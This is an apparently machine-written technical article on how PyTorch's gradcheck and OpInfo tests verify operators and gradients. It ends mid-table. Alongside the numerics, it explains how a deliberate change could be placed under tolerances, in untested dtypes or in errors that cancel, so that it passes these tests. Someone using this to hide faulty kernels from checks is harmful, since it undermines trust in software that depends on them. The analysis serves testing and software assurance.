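# PyTorch's gradcheck and OpInfo tests, and the numerical changes they would miss

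## Operators, gradients and tolerances in PyTorch

PyTorch is an open-source library for numerical computing, used mostly to build and train neural networks. Its basic object is the tensor, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a vector, a matrix or a stack of colour images. PyTorch provides thousands of functions on tensors, which its developers call operators, including addition, matrix multiplication and sorting. It also computes the derivatives of calculations built from operators. Training uses these derivatives to determine the direction in which each step moves a network's parameters.

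A bug in an operator affects every model that uses it, often with no error message, so PyTorch's developers run many automatic tests on proposed code changes. One of them, gradcheck, compares PyTorch's derivative of a function with an estimate made by slightly changing the function's inputs. Others compare an operator's output with an independent calculation, and PyTorch generates many of these tests from a registry of operator descriptions called OpInfo. To judge what such tests could miss, a reader needs to know what happens when a program calls an operator, how PyTorch computes a derivative, and why two correct calculations of the same number can disagree.

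### One call to torch.matmul

Suppose a Python program calls torch.matmul on two matrices, A and B, in the memory of an Nvidia GPU. PyTorch stores each matrix as a tensor, which records its sizes, its device (here "CUDA", PyTorch's label for Nvidia GPUs), its number format or dtype (here float32, a 32-bit format), and its strides, which give the distance in memory from one element to the next along each dimension, as well as the numbers themselves.

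Python passes the call to PyTorch's C++ code, where matmul does very little arithmetic itself. In *native functions*, the file that declares PyTorch's operators, matmul has a "composite" entry for ordinary tensors, meaning a single routine that calls other operators. It uses a dot product for two vectors, mv for a matrix and a vector, mm for two matrices, and bmm, the batched version, for two stacks of matrices. The choice can also depend on strides, so two calls with identical numbers and shapes can run through different operators because their data are laid out differently in memory. With the code change described in *Avoid copies in matmul*, matmul began to fold a batched product into a single mm or mv only where it could do so without copying data.

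In the example, the work goes to mm, and a component called the dispatcher finds the right code for it. The dispatcher keeps a table for every operator, with a slot for each "dispatch key" (ezyang, 2020, *Let's talk about the PyTorch dispatcher*). Some keys stand for devices and others for services such as derivative tracking. To choose a slot, the dispatcher takes the keys attached to the input tensors, adds any that the surrounding context has switched on, removes any that the context has switched off, and runs the function under the highest-ranking key that remains (Orenstein, 2026, *How Does the Dispatcher Work?*).

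If the program requests derivatives with respect to A and B, the highest-ranking key is the one for autograd, PyTorch's system for computing derivatives. The autograd function records what the derivative calculation will need later, turns off the autograd key and calls mm again. The CUDA key now ranks highest, so the GPU code runs. The surrounding code can also change the calculation itself. Inside a block that turns on autocast, a feature that adjusts precision operator by operator, another function first converts the inputs of mm to a 16-bit format for speed.

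The code that finally multiplies the matrices is called a kernel. For the form of mm that writes to a given output tensor, *native functions* lists five separately named routines: one for the CPU, one for CUDA, one for Apple's GPUs, and two for different kinds of sparse matrix, which store only the non-zero entries. A second choice follows inside the kernel, this time by dtype. ezyang (2019), in *PyTorch internals*, describes it as a simple switch among the formats that the kernel supports, needed because code that multiplies floating-point numbers differs from code that multiplies integers. (PyTorch has since replaced the mechanism that his talk gives for the device choice, but the division into two choices is still a good picture.)

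The routine PyTorch runs also depends on the hardware, the size of the operands and the installed software. On an Nvidia GPU, according to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *How at::mm works?*, the CUDA routine calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines. Another thread, *Matrix multiplication source code?*, describes bmm on the CPU, where PyTorch uses a simple kernel of its own for very small operands. For larger floating-point ones, it uses Intel's MKL library if available and otherwise calls mv repeatedly.

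The claim that PyTorch's matmul is correct covers many separately written pieces of code. A test that multiplies two small float64 matrices on a CPU runs almost none of the code that multiplies two large bfloat16 matrices on a GPU, although both calls have the same name in Python.

### Derivatives from stored formulas

PyTorch's developers write a derivative formula for each basic operator, and autograd applies that formula rather than working out derivatives from the kernel's source code. For mm, which computes the matrix product C = AB, if G holds the derivative of the final result (in training, usually a single number called the loss) with respect to each entry of C, then the derivative with respect to A is GBᵀ and the derivative with respect to B is AᵀG, where ᵀ marks a transposed matrix. An operator that only calls other operators needs no formula of its own, because autograd uses theirs.

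The kernel and the formula are separate pieces of code, and nothing in the dispatcher ensures that they match. A developer could implement the multiplication correctly but put an extra factor of two in the formula by mistake. Every output and reported loss would still be correct for the parameters in use, and only the training steps would be wrong. Some formulas also involve a choice. For example, the clamp operator, which limits values to a given range, has no derivative at the ends of the range, and PyTorch returns 1 there because that helps in practice.

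For a function with several inputs and outputs, the full set of derivatives forms a matrix called the Jacobian, J. In the notation of PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026), a function with N inputs and M outputs has an M × N Jacobian, and the entry in row i and column j is ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. Take two inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = x₁² x₂  
y₂ = x₁ + 3x₂

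At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, the outputs are 20 and 17. The derivatives of y₁ are 2x₁x₂ = 20 and x₁² = 4, and those of y₂ are 1 and 3, so the rows of J are (20, 4) and (1, 3).

Autograd normally never builds this matrix. It computes a product of J with a vector, and there are two ways to do that:

- **Backward mode** takes a vector v with one number per output and computes vᵀJ. With v = (1, 2) the answer is (1·20 + 2·1, 1·4 + 2·3) = (22, 10), which is the gradient of the single quantity y₁ + 2y₂ with respect to the two inputs.
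- **Forward mode** takes a vector u with one number per input and computes Ju. With u = (1, −1) the answer is (20 − 4, 1 − 3) = (16, −2), the rate at which each output changes when x₁ rises and x₂ falls at the same speed.

Setting v to (1, 0) and then to (0, 1) gives the rows of J, and setting u to the same two vectors gives its columns. Training uses backward mode because the loss is a single number, so v is 1 and one backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every parameter.

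Autograd combines the formulas using the chain rule. If a calculation applies f and then g, its Jacobian is the product J_g J_f, and backward mode evaluates vᵀJ_g J_f from the left: first vᵀJ_g from the formula for g, then that result times J_f from the formula for f. Each formula therefore only has to compute one product, not a full Jacobian. Multiplying two 1000 × 1000 matrices A and B involves two million inputs and one million outputs, so the Jacobian would have two trillion entries, whereas computing GBᵀ and AᵀG, where G is the gradient with respect to the output, takes only two more matrix multiplications. A wrong formula for g makes autograd pass the wrong vector to f, which makes the derivatives for everything earlier in the calculation wrong, even if all the other formulas are right.

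### Why correct results differ

A floating-point number is stored in binary scientific notation, with a sign, a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The dtype determines how many digits there are and how large the exponent can get.

| dtype | Significant binary digits | Decimal digits, roughly | Gap between 1 and the next number | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 16 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
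| float32 | 24 | 7 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 11 | 3 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2 | 0.0078 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Any result that falls between two representable numbers has to round to one of them, and this makes the order of additions matter. Between 2048 and 4096, float16 can represent only even integers. Adding 1 to 2048 gives 2049, which lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 2048. Adding another 1 does the same. But adding the two 1s to each other first gives 2, and 2048 + 2 is 2050. Hence

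(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050.

Float32 behaves the same way from 16,777,216 upwards. A contributor to the forum thread *Numerical error between batch and single instance computation* points out that swapping the two numbers in a single addition doesn't change the result. Grouping several additions differently can change it.

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind, often with thousands of terms. A GPU typically splits the sum among many threads and combines their partial sums, while a CPU library groups the terms differently, and neither grouping is the right one. For this reason, PyTorch does not guarantee bit-for-bit equality between CPU and GPU, between releases, or even between individual commits (recorded changes to the code) (*Numerical accuracy*, 2026). Even on one machine, the first matrix in the result of a batched product may differ from the product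 of the same two matrices computed alone.

Other differences come from hardware and settings. Recent Nvidia GPUs offer a fast mode, TensorFloat-32 (TF32), that uses only the first 10 bits after the leading digit of each float32 input. In this mode, multiplying a matrix by the identity can give a different matrix. PyTorch leaves TF32 off by default for matrix multiplication and on for convolution, the basic operation of image networks. For bfloat16 products, a default setting lets some GPUs reduce partial sums to bfloat16 precision. A calculation can also fail in one format and succeed in another. The length of the vector (10²⁰, 10²⁰) is about 1.41 × 10²⁰, which is within float32's range, but PyTorch returns infinity because squaring the entries gives 10⁴⁰, which is too large for float32. In float64, the same call gives the right answer.

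Legitimate numerical errors need not scatter evenly around the true value. According to PyTorch, the TF32 instructions on AMD's MI300 processors round down as they accumulate, which leaves a small negative bias that Nvidia's version does not have. A consistent bias in one direction is therefore weak evidence of a bug.

### The tolerance formula

A test that required identical bits would routinely reject correct kernels, so a test has to allow some difference between the actual and expected results. A fixed allowance, called the absolute tolerance or atol, works badly across different scales. Near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so an atol of 0.00001 would reject a result that is off by the smallest possible step. Near 0.000001, the same atol would accept zero or a result with the wrong sign.

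An allowance proportional to the expected value, the relative tolerance or rtol, adjusts to scale but breaks down at zero. If the true answer is 0, any proportion of it is also 0, and a sum whose terms ought to cancel will often leave a tiny remainder. PyTorch's comparison functions therefore add the two allowances:

|actual − expected| ≤ atol + rtol × |expected|

A reply in the forum thread *What is the mathematical terms or idea for torch.isclose?* similarly explains the combined tolerance as an absolute allowance plus something extra for large numbers.

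Because assert_close adds the absolute and relative tolerances, it allows large relative errors when expected values are small. For float32, the default rtol is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ and the default atol is 10⁻⁵. For an expected value of 1000, these allow an error of about 0.0013, or roughly one part in 760,000. For an expected value of 0.001, they allow an error of about 0.00001, or one per cent. If the expected value is 0.000005, a kernel that returned zero would pass.

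No single pair of tolerances suits every operator. Rounding error in sums, matrix products and convolutions tends to grow with the number of terms, according to a reply in *Why is the output of a linear layer different when the batch*, and the differences can become very large when the inputs are large enough. A tolerance has to be loose enough to allow ordinary rounding error on every device that runs the test. Other changes smaller than the tolerance then pass too, because the formula measures only the size of a difference, not its cause. Gradcheck applies the same formula to derivatives, with its own default values.

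### Mistakes and deliberate changes

PyTorch's guide to its test infrastructure presents the system as a way to validate thousands of combinations of operator, device and dtype without writing thousands of tests by hand. The troubles it discusses are ordinary engineering ones, such as differences between machines, tests that interfere with one another and limits of numeric precision. That is a sensible target. Someone who forgets a case or mistypes a sign in a formula usually does so without regard to the inputs that the tests will try, so if the mistake affects many inputs, a varied set of tests stands a good chance of hitting one of them. (The separation is not perfect. The same person may write both an operator and its test inputs, and can overlook the same case twice.)

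Unlike an accidental bug, a deliberate change can be placed where its author chooses. PyTorch's source code, test inputs, tolerances and lists of which dtypes run on which devices are all public, so the author can learn which calculations the tests compare and how closely. Many deliberate changes are open and harmless, such as a contributor's proposal to trade a little accuracy for speed. But the author could also be an insider who wants the numbers to shift unnoticed, or an outsider who has compromised the way PyTorch is distributed. A good record of catching accidental bugs is poor evidence that the tests would catch these hidden changes, because the people who introduced those bugs were not trying to avoid the tests.

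PyTorch's developers built their tests to catch mistakes, so a pass may be weaker evidence that a change is correct if the person who made it had read the tests first and could work around them.

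## How gradcheck compares a gradient with a finite difference

The caller gives gradcheck a function and some input tensors. If autograd's derivatives all match the finite-difference estimates within tolerance, gradcheck returns True. Otherwise, it raises an error by default.

### Columns from the function, rows from autograd

In its default mode, gradcheck builds the whole Jacobian twice. In the earlier example, y₁ = x₁²x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + 3x₂, it does this at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5.

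For the numerical version, gradcheck subtracts a small step, eps, from x₁ and runs the function, then sets x₁ to its original value plus eps and runs the function again. It divides the change in each output by the distance between the two inputs:

(f(x + eps) − f(x − eps)) / 2eps

This is called a central difference. Here it gives 20 for y₁ and 1 for y₂, which make up the first column of the Jacobian. Gradcheck restores x₁ and does the same with x₂ to get the second column, (4, 3).

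For the analytical version, it runs autograd's backward pass once for each output, which gives the rows (20, 4) and (1, 3). Gradcheck then compares the two matrices entry by entry. According to PyTorch's *gradcheck.py*, the numerical estimate takes the place of the expected value in the tolerance formula:

|autograd − numerical| ≤ atol + rtol × |numerical|

PyTorch's reference page *torch.autograd.gradcheck.gradcheck* gives the function's defaults as eps = 10⁻⁶, atol = 10⁻⁵ and rtol = 10⁻³. The relative tolerance, rtol, is about 770 times the default for comparing float32 outputs.

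The function f(x) = x³ has the true derivative 3x² = 12 at x = 2. Expanding the two cubes gives a numerical estimate of 12 + eps², or 12 + 10⁻¹². The allowed difference is 0.00001 + 0.001 × 12 = 0.01201. A formula that returned 24 or 12.02 would fail, but one that returned 12.01 would pass, although it is wrong by almost 0.1 per cent.

As with operator outputs, the tolerance is large relative to small expected values. At x = 0.001, the derivative of x³ is 0.000003, so small that even a formula with the wrong sign would pass. The strictness of the check therefore depends on the test inputs as well as the tolerances.

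### Truncation and rounding

A finite difference only estimates the gradient, because the function curves between the two points and the computer rounds the numbers. Making the step smaller reduces the error from curvature but increases the error from rounding.

The first is called truncation error, and a Taylor series gives its size:

f(x ± ε) = f(x) ± εf′(x) + (ε²/2)f″(x) ± (ε³/6)f‴(x) + …

Subtracting the Taylor expansion of f(x − ε) from that of f(x + ε) removes f(x) and the f″ term. Dividing the result by 2ε leaves f′(x) + (ε²/6)f‴(x), plus much smaller terms. The truncation error is therefore about ε²|f‴(x)|/6, as derived in *Derivative Computation in PINNs* (2026). For x³, the third derivative is 6, so the error is exactly ε².

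A simpler method would compare f(x + ε) with f(x). As *Tools for Scientific Computing* (2021) explains, the truncation error of this one-sided difference is proportional to ε rather than ε². For x³ at 2 with a step of 10⁻⁶, the truncation error would be about 0.000006, six million times that of the central difference.

Rounding error comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the computer calculates f(x + ε) and f(x − ε) as accurately as the dtype permits, so that each is off by at most half the gap between neighbouring numbers. If ε_m is the gap between 1 and the next number, the two errors together can reach roughly ε_m|f(x)|. Dividing by 2ε makes the rounding error in the derivative

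ε_m|f(x)| / 2ε.

The function x³ equals 8 at x = 2. In float64, a step of 10⁻⁶ gives a rounding error in the finite difference of up to about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 8 / (2 × 10⁻⁶), or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. In float32, the error can reach about 0.48 with the same step.

| Step | Truncation error | Rounding error, float64 | Rounding error, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.00005 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.005 |
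| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | the step rounds away entirely |

Rounding also affects the input. Float32 has no number equal to 2.000001 or 1.999999. The nearest ones are each about 0.00000095 from 2, so the actual step is smaller than intended. Dividing the resulting change in x³ by the intended 0.000002 gives 11.44 instead of 12. This difference exceeds the allowance of about 0.011, so gradcheck would reject a correct formula. The defaults are designed for float64, and gradcheck prints a warning when an input that needs a gradient has lower precision.

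The best step balances the two errors, and for a central difference it grows with the cube root of ε_m. For x³ at 2, it is about 8 × 10⁻⁶ in float64, close to the default. In float32 it is about 0.006, and the remaining error of about 0.0001 would fit within gradcheck's tolerance. Finite differences can therefore work in float32, but the step would need to be tuned to each function much more closely than in float64.

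A user ran into this problem in the forum thread *Gradients are different on single and double precision*. The user's own gradient check perturbed one entry at a time in a 140 × 120 tensor and measured the change in a sum of squared errors. With float64 and a step of 0.001, the estimates matched autograd to within about 0.1 per cent. With float32, the estimates were −1.95, 0, 1.95 and 1.95, while autograd gave −0.48, 1.30, 2.96 and 1.12.

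The repeated 1.95 suggests that float32 rounding is the cause. A sum of 16,800 such errors would typically be near 25,000, where neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.00195 apart. The loss could therefore change only in steps of 0.00195, and dividing by 0.001 turned each step into 1.95. K. Frank replied that autograd was unaffected because it evaluates a stored formula instead of taking differences.

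Dividing by such a small step also makes gradcheck sensitive to rough errors in the forward calculation. If a kernel accepted float64 inputs but converted them to float32 internally, the numerical derivative of x³ would again be 11.44, and the check would fail. The division doesn't magnify a smooth error in this way. If every value the kernel returned were 0.01 per cent too high, the numerical derivative would also be 0.01 per cent too high, which is well within the tolerance.

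For x³ in float64, the allowed difference is more than ten million times the rounding error. A much stricter test would work for this function, but some others need a looser one. If an output is near one million and its derivative is 0.01, rounding alone can shift the finite-difference estimate by about 0.0001, while gradcheck allows only 0.00002, so a correct formula could fail even with the default tolerances.

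Gradcheck can also reject correct formulas at corners. Suppose clamp limits x to the range from 0 to 1. At x = 1, a step up leaves the output at 1 and a step down lowers it by eps, so the central difference is 0.5. PyTorch's convention is a gradient of 1, so the comparison fails although neither value is a mistake. Developers must keep test inputs away from such points for the test to pass, so an ordinary gradcheck doesn't test the gradients PyTorch chose there.

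### Fast mode and Freivalds' check

Gradcheck builds the Jacobian both numerically and analytically, which takes a lot of computation. For example, multiplying two 10 × 10 matrices involves 200 input numbers and 100 outputs. Gradcheck runs the function 400 times for the numerical Jacobian and needs 100 backward passes for the analytical one. It runs each backward pass twice to check that the results repeat.

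Fast mode compares two numbers instead of the full Jacobians. It picks a random vector u with one entry per input and a random vector v with one entry per output, then tests whether vᵀJu has the same value when calculated by finite differences and by the backward pass. For the matrix product, this takes four function calls, two for each input matrix, and one backward pass, which is again run twice.

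The numerical side moves all the entries of an input tensor at once, in the direction u:

Ju ≈ (f(x + eps·u) − f(x − eps·u)) / 2eps

Gradcheck multiplies the finite difference, Ju, by v. For the analytical value, it runs a backward pass to get vᵀJ and multiplies that by u. In the two-input example, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, 0.6), the finite difference gives Ju = (15.2, 3), and multiplying by v gives 13.96. The backward pass gives vᵀJ = (16.6, 5), and multiplying by u also gives 13.96.

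PyTorch's *Implement faster gradcheck but not enabled for most things*, the commit that introduced fast mode, includes an example with a deliberate mismatch. The numerical Jacobian is the 4 × 4 identity matrix, and the analytical Jacobian is too high by 0.01 in all 16 entries. Their projections are 0.9195 and 0.9389, and gradcheck reports an error.

The difference between them, 0.0194, is 0.01 multiplied by the sum of u's entries and by the sum of v's entries. The product of the two sums must therefore be about 1.94. Fast mode multiplies atol by this same product but leaves rtol alone, so it allows a difference of

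0.00001 × 1.94 + 0.001 × 0.9195 ≈ 0.00094.

The actual difference is about 20 times as large. The default mode, often called slow mode, would reject this Jacobian by a wider margin. Where the numerical Jacobian has a zero, slow mode allows an error of only 0.00001, and the error of 0.01 is a thousand times that.

If the error shrinks but stays equal in every entry, slow mode fails until the error falls to 0.00001. With these vectors, fast mode starts to pass at about 0.00048, nearly 50 times higher. The large diagonal entries add to the relative tolerance for the whole projection, and that tolerance can also cover errors in entries that should be zero.

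### What the projection can miss

The idea behind fast mode resembles a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed in 1979 for checking whether C = AB, where all three are n × n matrices. As Raskhodnikova (2022) describes it in *Randomness in Computing*, the checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This requires only three matrix-vector multiplications, so the work grows with n², instead of roughly n³ for recomputing AB by ordinary matrix multiplication.

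The two vectors always match if C is correct. Otherwise, the difference matrix Δ = AB − C has at least one non-zero entry. If every entry of r is fixed except the one that multiplies this error, the product of that row with r can be zero for at most one of the remaining entry's two possible values, 0 and 1. A single test therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most one half, and k independent tests all miss it with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

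Mascagni, Ji and Li, in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017), replaced the zeros and ones with random numbers from a normal distribution. They proved that a wrong product then passes an exact comparison with probability zero, because the vectors r for which Δr = 0 form a flat set with fewer dimensions than the whole space, such as a line or a plane, and a vector chosen at random from a continuous distribution almost never lands on it.

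Fast mode has a similar guarantee in exact arithmetic. Δ is now the difference between the analytical and numerical Jacobians. If Δ isn't zero, vᵀΔu is almost never exactly zero for continuous random u and v. PyTorch explains fast mode this way, and describes it as faster "without affecting its correctness". But gradcheck compares the projections within a tolerance, so an error passes if its projection is small enough.

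Fast mode also compresses the result further than Freivalds' check does. Freivalds' check compares a whole vector, so an error in one row shows up in one entry of that vector. Fast mode then multiplies by v as well and adds all the rows together. Its vectors have entries between 0 and 1 before gradcheck scales them to length one, so none of them are negative. Dividing both sides of the tolerance rule by the product of the two sums turns fast mode into a test of averages:

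|average error| ≤ atol + rtol × |average Jacobian entry|

The weights in the averages come from u and v. The rule applies to the average of all the errors, so one wrong entry among many correct ones has little effect.

Imagine a function with 100 inputs that returns each of them unchanged. Its Jacobian is the 100 × 100 identity matrix, and with equal weights its average entry is 0.01. Fast mode then allows an average error of 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002. If one of the 10,000 entries is wrong by 0.2, the average error is also 0.00002, exactly at the limit. Slow mode would allow an error of 0.00101 if the entry were on the diagonal and 0.00001 if it were elsewhere. (Real weights vary, so the limit for a particular entry may be higher or lower.)

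Errors with opposite signs can also partly cancel in fast mode. The usual guarantee assumes that the error doesn't depend on the random vectors, which is reasonable for ordinary mistakes. Slow mode compares every entry separately, so it exposes both localised and cancelling errors if they are larger than its tolerance. Repeating fast mode with new vectors would help with chance cancellation, but less with an isolated error that the average dilutes every time.

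Fast mode is sometimes stricter than slow mode. For example, if a formula for the gradient of y = 1000x₁ − 1000x₂ returns derivatives of 1000.5 and −999.5, it passes in slow mode, which permits an error of about 1 in each. With u = (0.71, 0.71), the two numerical derivatives cancel, so the numerical projection and the relative tolerance are both zero. The analytical projection is about 0.71, so the formula fails in fast mode. When fast mode fails but every entry is within the slow-mode tolerance, PyTorch reports this and suggests turning fast mode off for that operator.

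### Complex inputs and second derivatives

For a complex input z = a + ib, gradcheck perturbs a and b separately to estimate ∂y/∂a and ∂y/∂b. It combines them into a single complex number, ∂y/∂a + i∂y/∂b, which is also what autograd returns when the output y is real. For example, if y = |z|² = a² + b² and z = 3 + 4i, the partial derivatives are 6 and 8, so the numerical and analytical derivatives should both be 6 + 8i.

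If the function returns complex numbers, gradcheck tests the real and imaginary parts of the output as two real functions. Fast mode uses separate random vectors for the real and imaginary directions of the input. A single complex vector would require twice as many finite differences. (The function's reference page still describes fast mode as limited to real functions, but PyTorch's newer explanation and the source code include complex ones.)

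Some programs also need derivatives of derivatives, for example when a loss includes the size of a gradient. PyTorch tests these with gradgradcheck, which applies gradcheck to the backward calculation itself:

F(x, v) = vᵀJ

Gradgradcheck treats the backward pass as a function F(x, v) of the input x and the incoming gradient v. Unless the caller supplies v, PyTorch draws its entries at random between −1 and 1. For x³, F(x, v) = 3x²v. At x = 2 and v = 0.5, the derivative of F is 6xv = 6 with respect to x and 3x² = 12 with respect to v. Gradgradcheck compares finite-difference estimates of both derivatives with the values autograd computes.

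The same trade-off applies when the finite difference uses gradients instead of function values. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) models rounding error as proportional to the size of the gradient and inversely proportional to the step. The division also amplifies small random variations in the gradient. If two runs of the backward pass differ by 10⁻¹⁰, dividing by 2 × 10⁻⁶ turns the difference into 0.00005, five times the absolute tolerance.

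A function can pass gradgradcheck even if its first derivative is wrong. Suppose the backward formula for x³ used 6x² instead of 3x². Gradgradcheck would differentiate 6x²v with respect to x, where v is the incoming gradient, both numerically and through autograd. It would get 12xv both times and pass. Gradcheck would find the mistake because it compares 6x² with a finite difference of x³.

### Other checks in the same call

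Both modes run each backward pass twice and, by default, require identical results. This catches formulas whose results depend on, for example, the order in which GPU threads finish. A developer can allow a small difference for operators known to vary. The test repeats only the backward pass, so it does not directly compare two runs of the forward function.

Gradcheck also checks that a backward formula multiplies by v, the vector that autograd passes into it. In slow mode, each v has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. If a function has only one output, v is 1, so a formula that omits this multiplication would still return the correct Jacobian. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.autograd.gradcheck* shows a separate test for this mistake, in which gradcheck passes zeros into the backward pass and requires zeros back.

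Those two tests still do not show that the formula multiplies by v correctly. A formula that squared every entry of v would pass both, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Fast mode would usually expose the error in a function with several outputs, because the v it uses contains fractions. With a single output, fast mode scales v to length one, which makes it equal to 1 again, so catching the error would require a separate test with a different incoming gradient.

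By default, gradcheck also tests undefined gradients. If the final loss doesn't depend on one of a function's outputs, autograd may pass a marker for "no gradient" instead of a tensor of zeros, and the formula has to treat the marker as zero. Gradcheck tests this with the gradients of all outputs undefined and, when there are several outputs, with one gradient undefined at a time.

PyTorch can process several incoming gradients together with a feature called vmap. PyTorch's *Add batched grad testing to gradcheck, turn it on in test_autograd* introduced a test that compares the batched result with two separate backward passes. Both calculations use the same derivative formula, so the test would not detect an error in the formula itself. The test is off by default in the public gradcheck function to avoid breaking other projects' tests. PyTorch's own tests call gradcheck through a wrapper that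 turns on some of the optional checks, as PyTorch's *Internal gradcheck wrapper in testing._internal that sets certain flags to True* describes.

Checking forward mode is another option that is off by default. For this check, slow mode builds autograd's Jacobian by columns, and fast mode compares every entry of Ju without using v. This makes fast mode closer to Freivalds' check, because an error in one output can't cancel an error in another.

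### What a pass establishes

The numerical and analytical derivatives both depend on the same function. Gradcheck never asks a second implementation what the function ought to return. For f(x) = x³ at x = 2, possible mistakes therefore have different results:

| Forward function | Stored derivative | Numerical result | Autograd result | Gradcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3x² | 12 | 12 | passes |
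| x³ | 6x² | 12 | 24 | fails |
| 1.05x³ | 3x² | 12.6 | 12 | fails |
| 1.05x³ | 3.15x² | 12.6 | 12.6 | passes |
| x³ + 0.1 | 3x² | 12 | 12 | passes |
| x³ | 3.002x² | 12 | 12.008 | passes |

The third row shows that gradcheck can detect a mistake in the forward function if the derivative formula doesn't share it. In the fourth row, the forward function and the derivative formula are wrong by the same factor, so they agree. In the fifth row, the forward function adds a constant, which doesn't change the derivative, so gradcheck misses the error even though the derivative formula is correct. Comparing the output with an independently calculated 2³ = 8 would expose the errors in the fourth and fifth rows. The last row has a small error in the derivative alone, which a tighter gradcheck tolerance would expose.

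The forward and backward code can share an error by accident. Suppose a developer means to implement the sample variance, which divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1, but uses the formula that divides by n. If the developer derives the gradient from the same formula, gradcheck will pass no matter how many inputs it tests, because the gradient is correct for the function in the code.

A composite operator has no gradient formula of its own, so its autograd gradient automatically agrees with the finite difference. If the developer adds an extra call, autograd differentiates that call too, and the two results still agree. A failure can reveal a bad formula in one of the smaller operators, but a pass gives almost no evidence that the developer chose the right sequence of calls.

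A pass shows that autograd's derivative agrees with the forward function, within the tolerance, at the inputs the test used. It gives no direct evidence about code branches those inputs never reached. A pass in float64 also doesn't test a separate float32 or bfloat16 kernel, even if training uses that kernel for nearly all of its work.

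## How the OpInfo registry generates tests

A developer who adds an operator to PyTorch can call gradcheck on it by hand. Testing it thoroughly takes much more work, because the operator also has to work on several devices, with several dtypes and with other parts of PyTorch, such as the compiler. With OpInfo, the developer describes the operator once, and PyTorch's test code generates tests from that description.

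### From two entries to hundreds

Before 2020, a test that covered many operators needed its own table of facts about them and its own code to loop over it. PyTorch's *Adds list of operator-related information for testing*, the change that created OpInfo, moved those facts into a shared list called op_db. The list began with two entries, cos and cosh, and only one test used it. That test called each operator with every dtype missing from its entry and checked that each call raised an error.

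A later change, PyTorch's *Adds opinfo-based autograd tests and (un)supported dtype tests*, added sample inputs to the entries and used them to run gradcheck and gradgradcheck on every operator in the list. The list had 305 entries by PyTorch 1.10, according to *OpInfos in PyTorch 1.10*. Most were for operators in PyTorch's main collection or in its collections for Fourier transforms, linear algebra and special functions.

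*Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025) describes a project that automatically generated kernels for MTIA, Meta's own AI chip, and used OpInfo tests to judge them. Even after leaving out every operator with 900 or more tests, and some that didn't suit the chip, the project had over 20,000 tests. The operator linalg.vector_norm, which computes the length of a vector, has hundreds.

The project counted a kernel as successful if it passed every test for its operator. PyTorch's developers claim less for a pass. In the comments of PyTorch's *core.py*, which defines the OpInfo class, they warn that writing an entry usually doesn't verify that an operator computes the right thing. (The copy of the file on the package host Gemfury has no version number, but its comments mention PyTorch 1.9, so it is later than that release.)

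A generic test contains no definition of the operator it tests. It can check that torch.sum gives the same result in two settings, or that its derivative matches a finite difference, but not that the result is the correct sum. To check that, a developer has to supply a second implementation to compare against. As of PyTorch 1.10, only elementwise functions of one tensor and some Fourier operators had one in their entries.

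### What an entry contains

An entry must include the operator's name, the dtypes it supports and a function that creates sample inputs. Most other fields have defaults. These are the main ones in the Gemfury copy of *core.py*:

| Field | What the developer supplies | What the tests do with it |
|---|---|---|
| dtypes, dtypesIfCUDA, dtypesIfROCM | Supported formats, with separate lists for Nvidia and AMD GPUs if they differ | Decide which versions of a test to generate |
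| backward_dtypes | Formats in which derivatives work | Decide where gradient tests apply |
| sample_inputs_func | A function that makes a small set of valid arguments | Call the operator in most tests |
| reference_inputs_func | A function that makes a larger and more varied set | Call the operator in a few quick tests |
| error_inputs_func | Invalid arguments, each with the error it should cause | Check that the operator raises that error |
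| ref | A second implementation that works on arrays from NumPy, a separate numerical library | Compare the two outputs |
| skips, decorators | Instructions for particular tests | Skip a test, expect it to fail or change its tolerance |

PyTorch tests that an operator works with every dtype listed in its OpInfo entry and raises an error for any dtype that isn't listed. A developer therefore can't avoid float16 tests just by leaving float16 out of the entry, because the operator would still accept float16 and the dtype test would fail.

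Similarly, if an entry lists an operator as having no second derivatives, a gradient test in PyTorch 2.6.0 tries to compute them and passes only if the attempt raises an error. These checks make it hard to misstate what an operator supports, but they look only for errors and don't compare any numbers.

Each sample input is one complete set of arguments. PyTorch's *torch.addcmul* defines addcmul, for instance, as

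input + value × tensor1 × tensor2,

where value is an ordinary number that defaults to 1. A sample input for addcmul needs three tensors and can also set value. That last choice matters, because the derivative with respect to tensor1 is value × tensor2. If every sample input left value at 1, a derivative formula that omitted value would pass gradcheck.

The developer can also choose which outputs gradcheck examines. For example, linalg.slogdet returns the sign of a matrix's determinant and the logarithm of the determinant's absolute value. Autograd can't differentiate the sign, so the sample input includes a small function that passes only the logarithm to gradcheck. A mistake in that function could hide an output that needs checking.

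### Twenty sample inputs for a sum

The file *core.py* includes a default function that provides sample inputs for reductions, which are operators, such as a sum, that combine many numbers into fewer. The function creates tensors of four shapes and calls the operator on each with several combinations of options. These options determine which dimensions to sum over and whether to keep each summed dimension with a size of 1.

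| Shape | Numbers in the tensor | Sample inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A single number | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 × 5 | 15 | 5 |
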